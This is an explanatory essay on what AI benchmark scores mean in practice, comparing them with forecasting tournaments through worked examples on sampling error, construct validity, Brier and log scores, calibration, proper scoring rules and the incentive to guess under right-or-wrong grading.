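# What AI benchmark scores mean in real-world terms

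## What a benchmark score reports and how people read it

An AI benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, usually scored as a single percentage. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Buyers, regulators and journalists want to know what a score implies about how a system will do on work outside the test.

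A benchmark has three parts. The items are the individual tasks or questions. The harness is the software, tools, prompts and limits under which the model runs. The scoring rule turns the model's answers into points. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, each item is an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) from a popular Python project. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking tests that already passed. The score is the share of issues for which the model's solution passes.

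The harness is easy to overlook, and it can matter more than the choice of model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported two results for the same OpenAI model on the same unfamiliar puzzle games, both at maximum reasoning effort. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Both scores are correct, and each measures the model together with its harness.

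A forecasting tournament is a competition in which people or AI systems state probabilities for events that nobody can yet know, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates before a given date. The organisers wait, record what happened and score the forecasts. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

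Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to each of two events, of which one happens, scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34. Giving both events 50% would have scored 0.25.

The forecaster's 80% is a probability given in advance for one event, while the benchmark's 80% is the share of answers already marked correct. Over many forecasts, the organisers can check the forecaster's calibration, meaning whether events called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

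### Four readings of 80%

Take an invented model that attempts 500 software issues, once each, and solves 400 of them. People read the resulting 80% in at least four ways:

1. The model solved 80% of these 500 issues.
2. The model would solve 80% of issues drawn the same way.
3. The model has an 80% chance of solving the reader's own issue.
4. The model has 80% of the skill of a software engineer.

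Reading a score as a plain count of tasks solved requires only an accurate report of the harness and a scoring rule that marks correctly, but even these conditions aren't always met. A task counts as solved when the model's answer passes the checks someone wrote, and those checks can be wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. A capable model could fail such a task by saving the script somewhere else. In a customer-service benchmark, one of Anthropic's models found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did, but the scoring rule counted it as a failure.

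To get from these 500 issues to issues of the same kind, one has to suppose that the 500 are a random sample from a much larger pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, builds his statistics for language-model tests on exactly this supposition. The pool is hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and the quantity to estimate is the model's average score over all of it. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error (roughly, how far a sample's percentage typically lands from the pool's) is

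$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of items: 50 issues would give about ±11 points, and 5,000 would give about ±1.1.

This formula treats each issue as an independent draw, but software issues tend to come in batches from the same projects. A model that can handle one project's code will probably solve several of its issues, so 500 issues from a dozen projects provide less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller shows that on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for the grouping by passage about tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, the correction was only 10%. If the invented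 benchmark's standard error doubled, its interval would widen to ±7 points.

Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Suppose a rival solves 83% of the same 500 issues. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference, and a 95% interval of −1.8 to +7.8 for the rival's three-point lead. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item, because both face the same easy and hard items and much of that variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the interval narrows to between −0.4 and +6.4, which includes zero, so the lead could still be due to chance in the choice of issues.

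*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2026, uses "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for its performance across all similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean. The distinction can change the result of a comparison, because two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

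The assumption of a random sample can also be wrong, and then the interval doesn't protect against the error. In *Compass and certificate*, Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo recounts the best-known case. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark can be a poor guide to the level of performance but a good guide to its direction, though he adds that training aimed at the test can distort the ranking too. Practitioners seem to have reached a similar view through experience. Those interviewed by Hardy and colleagues for *More than Marketing?* (2024) all used benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy work often judged the scores inadequate for substantive decisions.

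A benchmark's average score equals the chance of success on a reader's own task only if that task is a random draw from the benchmark's pool and the reader knows nothing that sets it apart. Most readers know a good deal that does. For example, their code may be private, or written in C++ where the benchmark used Python. The bug report may be three words long, or the fix may have to satisfy a colleague as well as the tests. Any of these differences could change the chance of success a lot, and the size of the change can't be worked out from the score. The reader's harness will probably differ from the benchmark's as well.

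Even inside the benchmark, 80% need not be the chance on any particular item. One model might have an 80% chance on every issue. Another might always solve 400 of the issues and never solve the other 100. Both would be expected to score 80%, with the same published interval, but they behave very differently in use:

| | 80% chance on every issue | Always solves 400, never solves 100 |
|---|---|---|
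| Expected score on one run | 80% | 80% |
| Share of issues solved at least once in three tries | 99% | 80% |
| Share of issues solved three times out of three | 51% | 80% |

Someone whose issue resembles the hopeless 100 will get no help from the second model, however many times they try. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic notes that every task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. NIST examined two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models' results on a given question were fairly consistent from run to run, and success rates varied more between questions. On logic puzzles about valid and invalid arguments, results on a given question were less consistent, and success rates varied less between questions. Detecting this difference requires running each question more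 than once.

Adding more items would not help either. With 500,000 issues, the interval around 80% would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but the owner of a particular issue would know no more about that issue than before.

Saying that a model with a score of 80% has 80% of an engineer's skill requires three more assumptions. The first is that the skill is a single quantity with a zero and a unit, so that 80% of it means something. The second is that an engineer would score 100%. If engineers working under the same limits solved 70% of the issues, the same arithmetic would give the model 114% of an engineer's skill. The third is that fixing issues represents the whole job. *Validity*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives the example of a "coding ability" benchmark that tests only the completion of Python functions and leaves out debugging, system design, documentation and code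 review.

The claims about the reader's issue and about an engineer's skill both go beyond the sample, but they differ in how one could check them. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which somebody can observe directly, from a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can. Its example is a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Claiming that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook goes a little beyond that evidence, and anyone with the textbook can test the claim. Claiming that it has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert goes much further, and no single observation would settle it. Success on the reader's issue is a criterion, because the reader can give the model the issue and see whether it succeeds, while an engineer's skill is a construct.

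### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about the quality the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as intelligence and extraversion. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, illustrates it with online puzzle games that congratulate players on being smarter than most chief executives. The game may time the player accurately, but speed at sudoku is a poor sign of who is smarter.

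A test can do very well on every internal check and still not support the conclusion people draw from it. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change between runs. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site. The scores are repeatable, but they measure memory of particular solutions. The lab therefore treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, since the same 80% may be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another.

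Comparing how benchmarks rank models can partly test whether they measure what their labels say. Two reasoning benchmarks, for example, should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as strongly as those that shared a label, so tests labeled "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often agreed only weakly. The multiple-choice accuracy score of BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. Even if all 56 benchmarks ranked models the same way, that wouldn't show how well any of the models would do at work.

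*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest count of how often benchmark builders deal with these problems. It began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, first checked against human labels on a sample of 50, cut them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

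Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues' article for general readers says that about half the papers gave no clear definition, which the review supports only if a contested definition counts as unclear. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers, a generous count that includes those merely suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers made the comparisons that would help someone who has a particular task to do: 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

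The papers were weaker on statistics. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of most of the papers could not tell a three-point lead from chance without doing the calculations themselves. Only 17.1% used random sampling, even in part, to choose their items, although the standard error of 1.8 points assumes random sampling.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and everything published since 2024. But the gaps it found in benchmark papers are hard to attribute to coding errors. Most papers in the sample did not estimate how much scores might differ on other items of the same kind, which is the easier uncertainty to quantify, and nearly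 half gave no argument that the score measures what the benchmark's name implies.

Someone with a particular software issue to fix needs to know how likely the model is to fix it. What evidence would justify reading a benchmark score of 80% as an 80% chance that the model will fix that issue?

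## How forecasting tournaments test their scores against events

Forecasting tournaments test a forecaster's 80% by counting how often the events given that probability happen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

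The intelligence community chose the questions, which ranged from oil prices to leadership changes in Zimbabwe (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Each question named an event and a deadline precisely enough for a judge to record the outcome later. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy, in any way, before 1 January 2012. Volunteers estimated the probability of each event, from 0% to 100%, and could change their estimates as often as they liked until the question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) analyses the 199 questions that closed in the first two years, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

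A deadline and a numerical probability matter because vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that when an event hasn't happened, forecasters can always say that it nearly did or is still coming.

The official measure was a Brier score. The organisers computed a score for every day a question was open, averaged the days within each question, and then averaged the questions (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). A single average of all the daily scores would have given a question open for 300 days thirty times the weight of one open for ten.

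Published Brier scores can be on different scales, so they aren't always directly comparable. The tournament used Brier's original version, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a forecast on a yes-or-no question can score from 0 to 2. If a forecaster says 90% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.01 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no", or 0.02 in total. The formula given earlier counts only the "yes" error, which gives 0.01 here and a range of 0 to 1. The scores below use the 0–1 scale, halved where necessary.

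One answer in an online discussion, *Is there an intuitive way to explain how much better superforecasters are*, mistakenly takes the best volunteer's score of 0.14 to mean typical forecasts of 65% for things that happened and 35% for things that didn't. The score should be halved first, which gives about 74% and 26%.

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In September 2011, forecasters in the tournament were asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone,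 although the trained teams were more accurate over the whole tournament. One stabbing can't show whether 20% was a bad estimate, but with a few hundred questions, researchers can group the forecasts near 20% and see how often those events happened.

### A calibration table

Suppose a forecaster, Ana, answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She gives 50 events an 80% chance, and 35 of them happen. She gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 15 of them happen.

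| Ana's forecast | Number of events | Number that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 20% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Ana is overconfident by ten points in both rows. But her forecasts do separate the events, since those she called likely happened more than twice as often as those she called unlikely. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into parts that measure these two things:

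$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $k$ stands for a row of the table, $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in that row, $f_k$ is the forecast, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all events that happened. For Ana, half of all the events happened, so:

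- calibration error = (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 in the 80% row and (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01 in the 20% row, which average 0.01
- discrimination = (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0.5)² = 0.04, which average 0.04
- uncertainty = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- Brier score = 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is the score someone would get by forecasting the overall rate, here 50%, for every event. Ana can lower her score by discriminating better or by reducing her calibration error.

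Suppose Ben says 50% to all 100 questions. Half the events happen, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless because they give nobody a reason to prepare for one event rather than another. His discrimination is zero and his Brier score is 0.25, worse than Ana's. Ana's forecasts, unlike Ben's, can also be improved by a simple correction. Anyone who has her record can read her 80% as 70% and her 20% as 30%, which would improve her score to 0.21.

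That repair assumes that Ana is overconfident, not unlucky. If 50 independent events each have an 80% chance, 35 or fewer of them will happen about 6% of the time, so the 80% row alone leaves some doubt. Both rows together are more convincing, because Ana expected the likelier outcome to occur 80 times in 100 and it occurred 70 times. Chance would produce a shortfall this large only about 1% of the time.

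Rows with few forecasts also inflate the calibration error. With 50 forecasts in each row, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% and 20% would show an average error of 0.003 from chance alone. With five in each row, the average error would be 0.03, three times Ana's error.

Tournaments have a further problem because their questions are so mixed. If every question asks whether it will rain tomorrow, "yes" always means the same thing, but a tournament question about a president could just as easily be worded so that "yes" means he stays or that he goes. Suppose the organisers had reworded the 50 questions on which Ana said 20%, so that each asked whether the event would fail to happen. Ana would then say 80% to all 100 questions, and the correct answer to 70 of them would be yes. Her Brier score would still be 0.22 and her calibration error 0.01. But uncertainty would fall to 0.7 ×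 0.3 = 0.21, and her discrimination would fall from 0.04 to zero because she now gives every question the same number, even though she knows as much as before. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the components over the different ways of grouping the answers. Without a step like this, a discrimination figure for a mixed set of questions depends partly on how the questions were worded.

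In the real tournament, Mellers and colleagues found that the volunteers were remarkably well calibrated, though somewhat overconfident at every level and most overconfident when they said 100%. At the end of the first year, the project took the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. In the second year, the superforecasters were better calibrated than everyone else, but a large part of their advantage came from discrimination, which Mellers and colleagues, following Murphy, call "resolution".

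### Whether fine gradations carry information

A forecaster who says "80%" rather than "likely" claims more exact knowledge, and many foreign policy analysts doubt that anyone has it. But vague wording can mislead. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

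Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), who tell that story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether the extra precision made forecasts more accurate. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers had made on 380 questions, rounded them to coarser steps and scored them again. With two steps, for example, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above it became 75%. Three steps correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. Seven steps match the number of verbal categories, from "remote" to "almost certain", in US intelligence guidelines. If the fine gradations had been noise, rounding would not have made the scores worse. The table shows the percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score on a question.

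| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, mean (median) | Superforecasters, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| 3 steps | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| 2 steps | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The very large means for superforecasters should be taken with some care, and the medians are a better guide. Superforecasters often gave near-certain forecasts that proved right, so their original scores were tiny, with a median over questions of 0.032. Someone who gives 3% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is nearly seventy times worse but a difference of only 0.06. Rounding also hurt less certain forecasts. Even between 43% and 56%, rounding to seven steps made superforecasters' scores 1.8% worse on average, and the loss was larger in every band further from 50%.

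Among forecasters as a whole, however, the median score improved slightly when Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts below 14% or above 86% to the middle of their bands. This is what one would expect if many forecasters are overconfident, since rounding makes their most extreme forecasts less extreme.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of steps to which a forecaster's probabilities could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. It was about 11 for the average superforecaster, which makes each step roughly nine percentage points wide, and fewer than four for a forecaster of average accuracy outside that group. The research group AI Impacts first wrote that superforecasters were using all 101 whole percentages, but later added a note that this may be wrong. The true limit could be finer than Friedman's team found, because a small loss is hard to detect in someone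 who has made few forecasts. The evidence supports treating a superforecaster's 80% and 70% as different claims, but does not yet support doing the same for 80% and 79%.

### What a difference in score is worth

Ana's score of 0.22 is better than Ben's 0.25, but few people know what a difference of 0.03 means in practice. One way to find out is to calculate how much each set of forecasts would cost someone who acted on it.

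Weather forecasters have long used a simple model for this. Suppose an event would cost a company $100,000, and protection against the whole loss costs $30,000. Buying protection makes sense when the chance of the event is above 30%. This ratio of price to loss is the company's action threshold, $t$, and it buys protection whenever the forecast $p$ is higher than $t$.

Compare the company with one that knows the future. The company can go wrong by buying protection that it turns out not to need, which wastes $t$ (counting the $100,000 as 1). It can also go unprotected when the event happens. Then it loses 1 where it could have paid $t$, so the mistake costs $1 - t$. (CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, adds up the company's full expenses instead; subtracting what a perfect forecast would have cost gives the same result.)

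Different companies have different thresholds. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the average cost of acting on a forecast of $p$ is

$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} \ \text{ if the event happens,} \qquad \int_0^p t\,dt = \frac{p^2}{2} \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Each of these is half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss of a decision-maker who could have any threshold. Ana's lead of 0.03 is worth 1.5% of the amount at stake, or $1,500 per event when the stake is $100,000.

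But that is an average across possible prices, and a real company pays only one of them. The next table shows the average cost per event of following each forecaster, compared with perfect foresight.

| Price of protection | Following Ana | Following Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $25,000 | $15,000 | $12,500 |
| $40,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $60,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $75,000 | $15,000 | $12,500 |
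| $90,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Average over all prices from $0 to $100,000 | $11,000 | $12,500 |

If protection costs $10,000, Ana and Ben are equally good, because the company buys it every time whichever of them it follows. At $25,000, Ben is better, even though he knows nothing. When Ana says 20%, the company goes without protection, but those events happen 30% of the time, so protection would have been worth buying. Her overconfidence hurts the company when its threshold for buying protection lies between her forecast and the actual frequency. Someone who knows their own threshold is therefore better off calculating their losses from the forecaster's record, and treating the Brier score as a summary for people whose thresholds are unknown or varied. As Richardson notes in *Predictability and Economic Value*, the model assumes that the user can put a number on the consequences and cares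 only about the average expense. The second assumption fails for a company that one uninsured loss would bankrupt.

The log score has a different interpretation, from gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who has some inside information and reinvests his winnings. If he bets everything each time, he maximises his expected wealth, but he will eventually lose a bet and go broke. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he divides it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, whatever the odds.

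If a bettor puts a share $q$ of her money on the outcome that occurs, and each dollar on it returns $\alpha$ dollars, her capital is multiplied by $q\alpha$. The logarithm of her capital therefore changes by $\log q + \log \alpha$, where $\log q$ is her log score. The odds are the same for every bettor, so the difference between two bettors' growth rates is the difference between their average log scores.

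Suppose a bookmaker offers even odds on all of Ana's and Ben's events, so that a winning stake doubles. Ben puts half his money on each side every time and ends with what he started with. Ana puts 80% of her money on the outcome she thinks more likely and 20% on the other, so her money is multiplied by 1.6 when she is right and by 0.4 when she is wrong. After she has been right 70 times and wrong 30 times, each dollar she started with has become about $224. If she had split her money 70/30, matching how often she was right, it would have become about $3,700.

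Overconfidence can lose a bettor far more money than the Brier score reflects. If Ana had said 95% and 5%, her Brier score would have been 0.27, slightly worse than Ben's 0.25, but her dollar would have shrunk to less than a billionth of a dollar. If she had said 100% and been wrong once, she would have had nothing left, and her log score would have been minus infinity. In the data that Friedman and colleagues used, 19% of forecasts were 0% or 100%, so they changed these to 1% and 99% to avoid infinite log scores.

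The log score is the right measure when losses compound. Kelly gives an example where they don't, in which a gambler can bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. Mellers and colleagues found the same effects of training and teamwork with the Brier score, the log score and a third rule, so the choice of score made little difference to the tournament's main findings.

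### Proper scoring rules and the Brier Index

A calibration table is only informative if forecasters report what they actually believe. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by doing so, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. Her expected score is

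$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so she gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The log score is also strictly proper. Kelly's result expresses the same property, since a gambler's money grows fastest when he bets in proportion to the probabilities he believes.

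Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a tournament used the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she says 100%, she expects only 0.30. Forecasters scored this way would learn to say 0% or 100% every time, making the tournament's calibration tables worthless.

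This bears on a recent attempt to make Brier scores easier to read. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose what they call the Brier Index, and they now use it as the main measure on ForecastBench, their test of AI forecasting:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 100%, one who always says 50% scores 50%, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0%. The square root undoes the squaring, and subtracting from 1 makes higher scores better. Ben's index is 50% and Ana's is 53.1%. Someone would also score 53.1% by giving a 53.1% chance to every event that happened and a 46.9% chance to every event that didn't. Ana was on the right side of 50% for 70 of her 100 questions, so her index is not the share she got right.

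Kučinskas and colleagues also state that the index is strictly proper, because a better Brier score always means a better index. A reader objected in the comments that on a single question the index reduces to the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The objection is right, as one can check with an event whose true probability is 0.7:

- Reporting 1 earns an index of 100 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected index is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70.
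- Reporting 0.7 earns 70 if the event happens and 30 if it doesn't, so the expected index is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58.

The forecaster gains 12 points by exaggerating. The argument from ordering fails because taking a square root can reverse the order of two averages, even though it keeps any two scores in the same order. A forecaster has to compare averages over several possible scores because she chooses her forecast before she knows the outcome.

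The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the index takes the square root only once, after averaging. With many questions, the average Brier score will almost certainly be close to its expected value. Over such a narrow range, the square root is nearly a straight line, so taking it barely changes the incentive to report honestly. If every event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster still maximizes the expected index by reporting 100% when there are two questions. The best report falls to about 72% with ten questions and about 70.2% with a hundred, when the gain from exaggerating is negligible.

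So the claim that the index is strictly proper is false, but the error does little harm on a test with hundreds of questions. The index also ranks forecasters exactly as the Brier score does, provided they all answer the same questions. But computing an index for each question and then averaging the indexes amounts to using the plain-distance rule, which restores the full incentive to exaggerate.

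### Luck, difficulty and new kinds of question

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe, but it does not ensure that the best forecaster wins. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, setting the true probabilities himself. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random, and these amounts ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In head-to-head comparisons, a contestant who missed by 10 points beat one who missed by 15 about 78% of the time. But the overall winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

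A less accurate forecaster can win a tournament because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate contestants vary more. Aldous gives a simple case in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and is certain to get a total squared error of 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, but about a 15% chance of beating 25. Among a couple of hundred such forecasters, a few will be very lucky, and one of them will come first.

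How much this applies to real tournaments depends on two assumptions in the simulation. The first is that some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous made even the best of them miss by 5, 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants became more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The second is that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to err in the same direction, so luck separates their scores less. Aldous calls this second assumption the more serious weakness of the model.

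The Good Judgment Project's results show that its rankings were not mostly luck. AI Impacts' summary of the published results gives a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status. If one year's ranking had been mostly luck, the top 2% would have scattered across the field the next year. The persistence may partly reflect how the project treated superforecasters, because it put them in teams with each other and gave them a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues say they don't know how well the same people would have done without the title. For someone choosing a forecaster, a second year of good results is much better evidence than a single first-place finish.

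Scores can also mislead because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a set of questions concerns rare events, of which 5% happen. Someone who says 5% every time gets a Brier score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, about half the superforecasters' average of 0.093 in Friedman and colleagues' data, with no skill beyond knowing the base rate. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and even within one tournament people may pick the easier questions. Because the project's volunteers chose which questions to answer, Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score on a question with the scores of others who had answered it.

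Timing also affects difficulty. In the first year, the scores of untrained volunteers working alone improved from about 0.22 in the first week of a question to 0.16 in the last, because more was known by then. A forecaster can therefore look better by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, rescored four years of tournament data, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions, using rules that account for when people forecast. This changed which forecasters looked good and cast doubt on whether training and teamwork help, although Mellers and colleagues had found that both still helped after adjusting for when people first forecast and how often they updated.

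Schuler and colleagues prefer a rule that gives more weight to errors made late, because they think late questions are easier and a good forecaster shouldn't miss them. They also favor it because it gives superforecasters better scores than the alternatives do. That is weak support, since the project had used Brier scores to pick the superforecasters. A government that wants early warning might reasonably weight the early days more, so there may be no single ranking of forecasters that is right for every user.

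Forecasters who are well calibrated on one kind of question may not be on another. The tournament's questions mostly concerned geopolitics, and the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. According to AI Impacts, the organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. AI Impacts argues that the habits of good forecasters look like general skills, and that forecasters who were accurate on some geopolitical questions tended to be accurate on others, but it accepts that the data do not directly test forecasts about events decades away or in other fields. On new kinds of question, a forecaster may still be more accurate than her rivals even if the events she gives an 80% chance no longer happen 80% of the time. Mellers and colleagues found that calibration changed even within the tournament. When forecasters said 100% in the first fifth of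 a question's life, they were right about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth.

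## How benchmark scoring rules differ from forecasting rules

A forecaster who thinks an event is 55% likely submits a different probability from one who thinks it is 99% likely, and gets a different score. On most benchmarks, a model that is 55% sure of an answer submits the same answer as a model that is 99% sure, and both earn one point if it is right. So anyone comparing a benchmark's 80% with a forecaster's 80% should first find out what the benchmark's scoring rule counts. The table lists what to check, roughly in the order an evaluator has to decide it.

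| What to check | Forecasting tournament | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the entrant submits | A probability | Usually an answer, a piece of code or a series of actions; occasionally a stated confidence as well |
| Who settles the truth | The event | An answer key, a test suite, or a person or language model acting as grader |
| What a confident error costs | Much more than a hesitant one | Usually no more than any other failure |
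| What abstaining earns | Saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, between the best (0) and the worst (1) | Usually nothing, the same as an error |
| How many attempts count | One forecast at a time, which the forecaster may revise | One attempt, the best of several, or all of several |
| Whether partial work counts | A forecast can be nearly right, but the event either happens or doesn't | Sometimes all or nothing, sometimes a share of the steps |
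| What the score's reference point is | The base rate, or other forecasters on the same questions | Often none; sometimes random guessing, human performance or other models |

In a forecasting tournament, judges only record whether the event happened, but on a benchmark the grader's standards become part of the score. A sample item usually shows what the model submits, though finding out who grades it can take longer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, uses a language model to compare each answer with the key. The coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it, according to the list of tests that accompanies *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a leaderboard from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations, uses blind comparisons between two models' work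 to produce an Elo rating, the kind of scale that ranks chess players. A model's score there shows how it compares with other models, not what share of its work was good enough.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about some fact. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, answering earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Answering would still be better if the chance were 3%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

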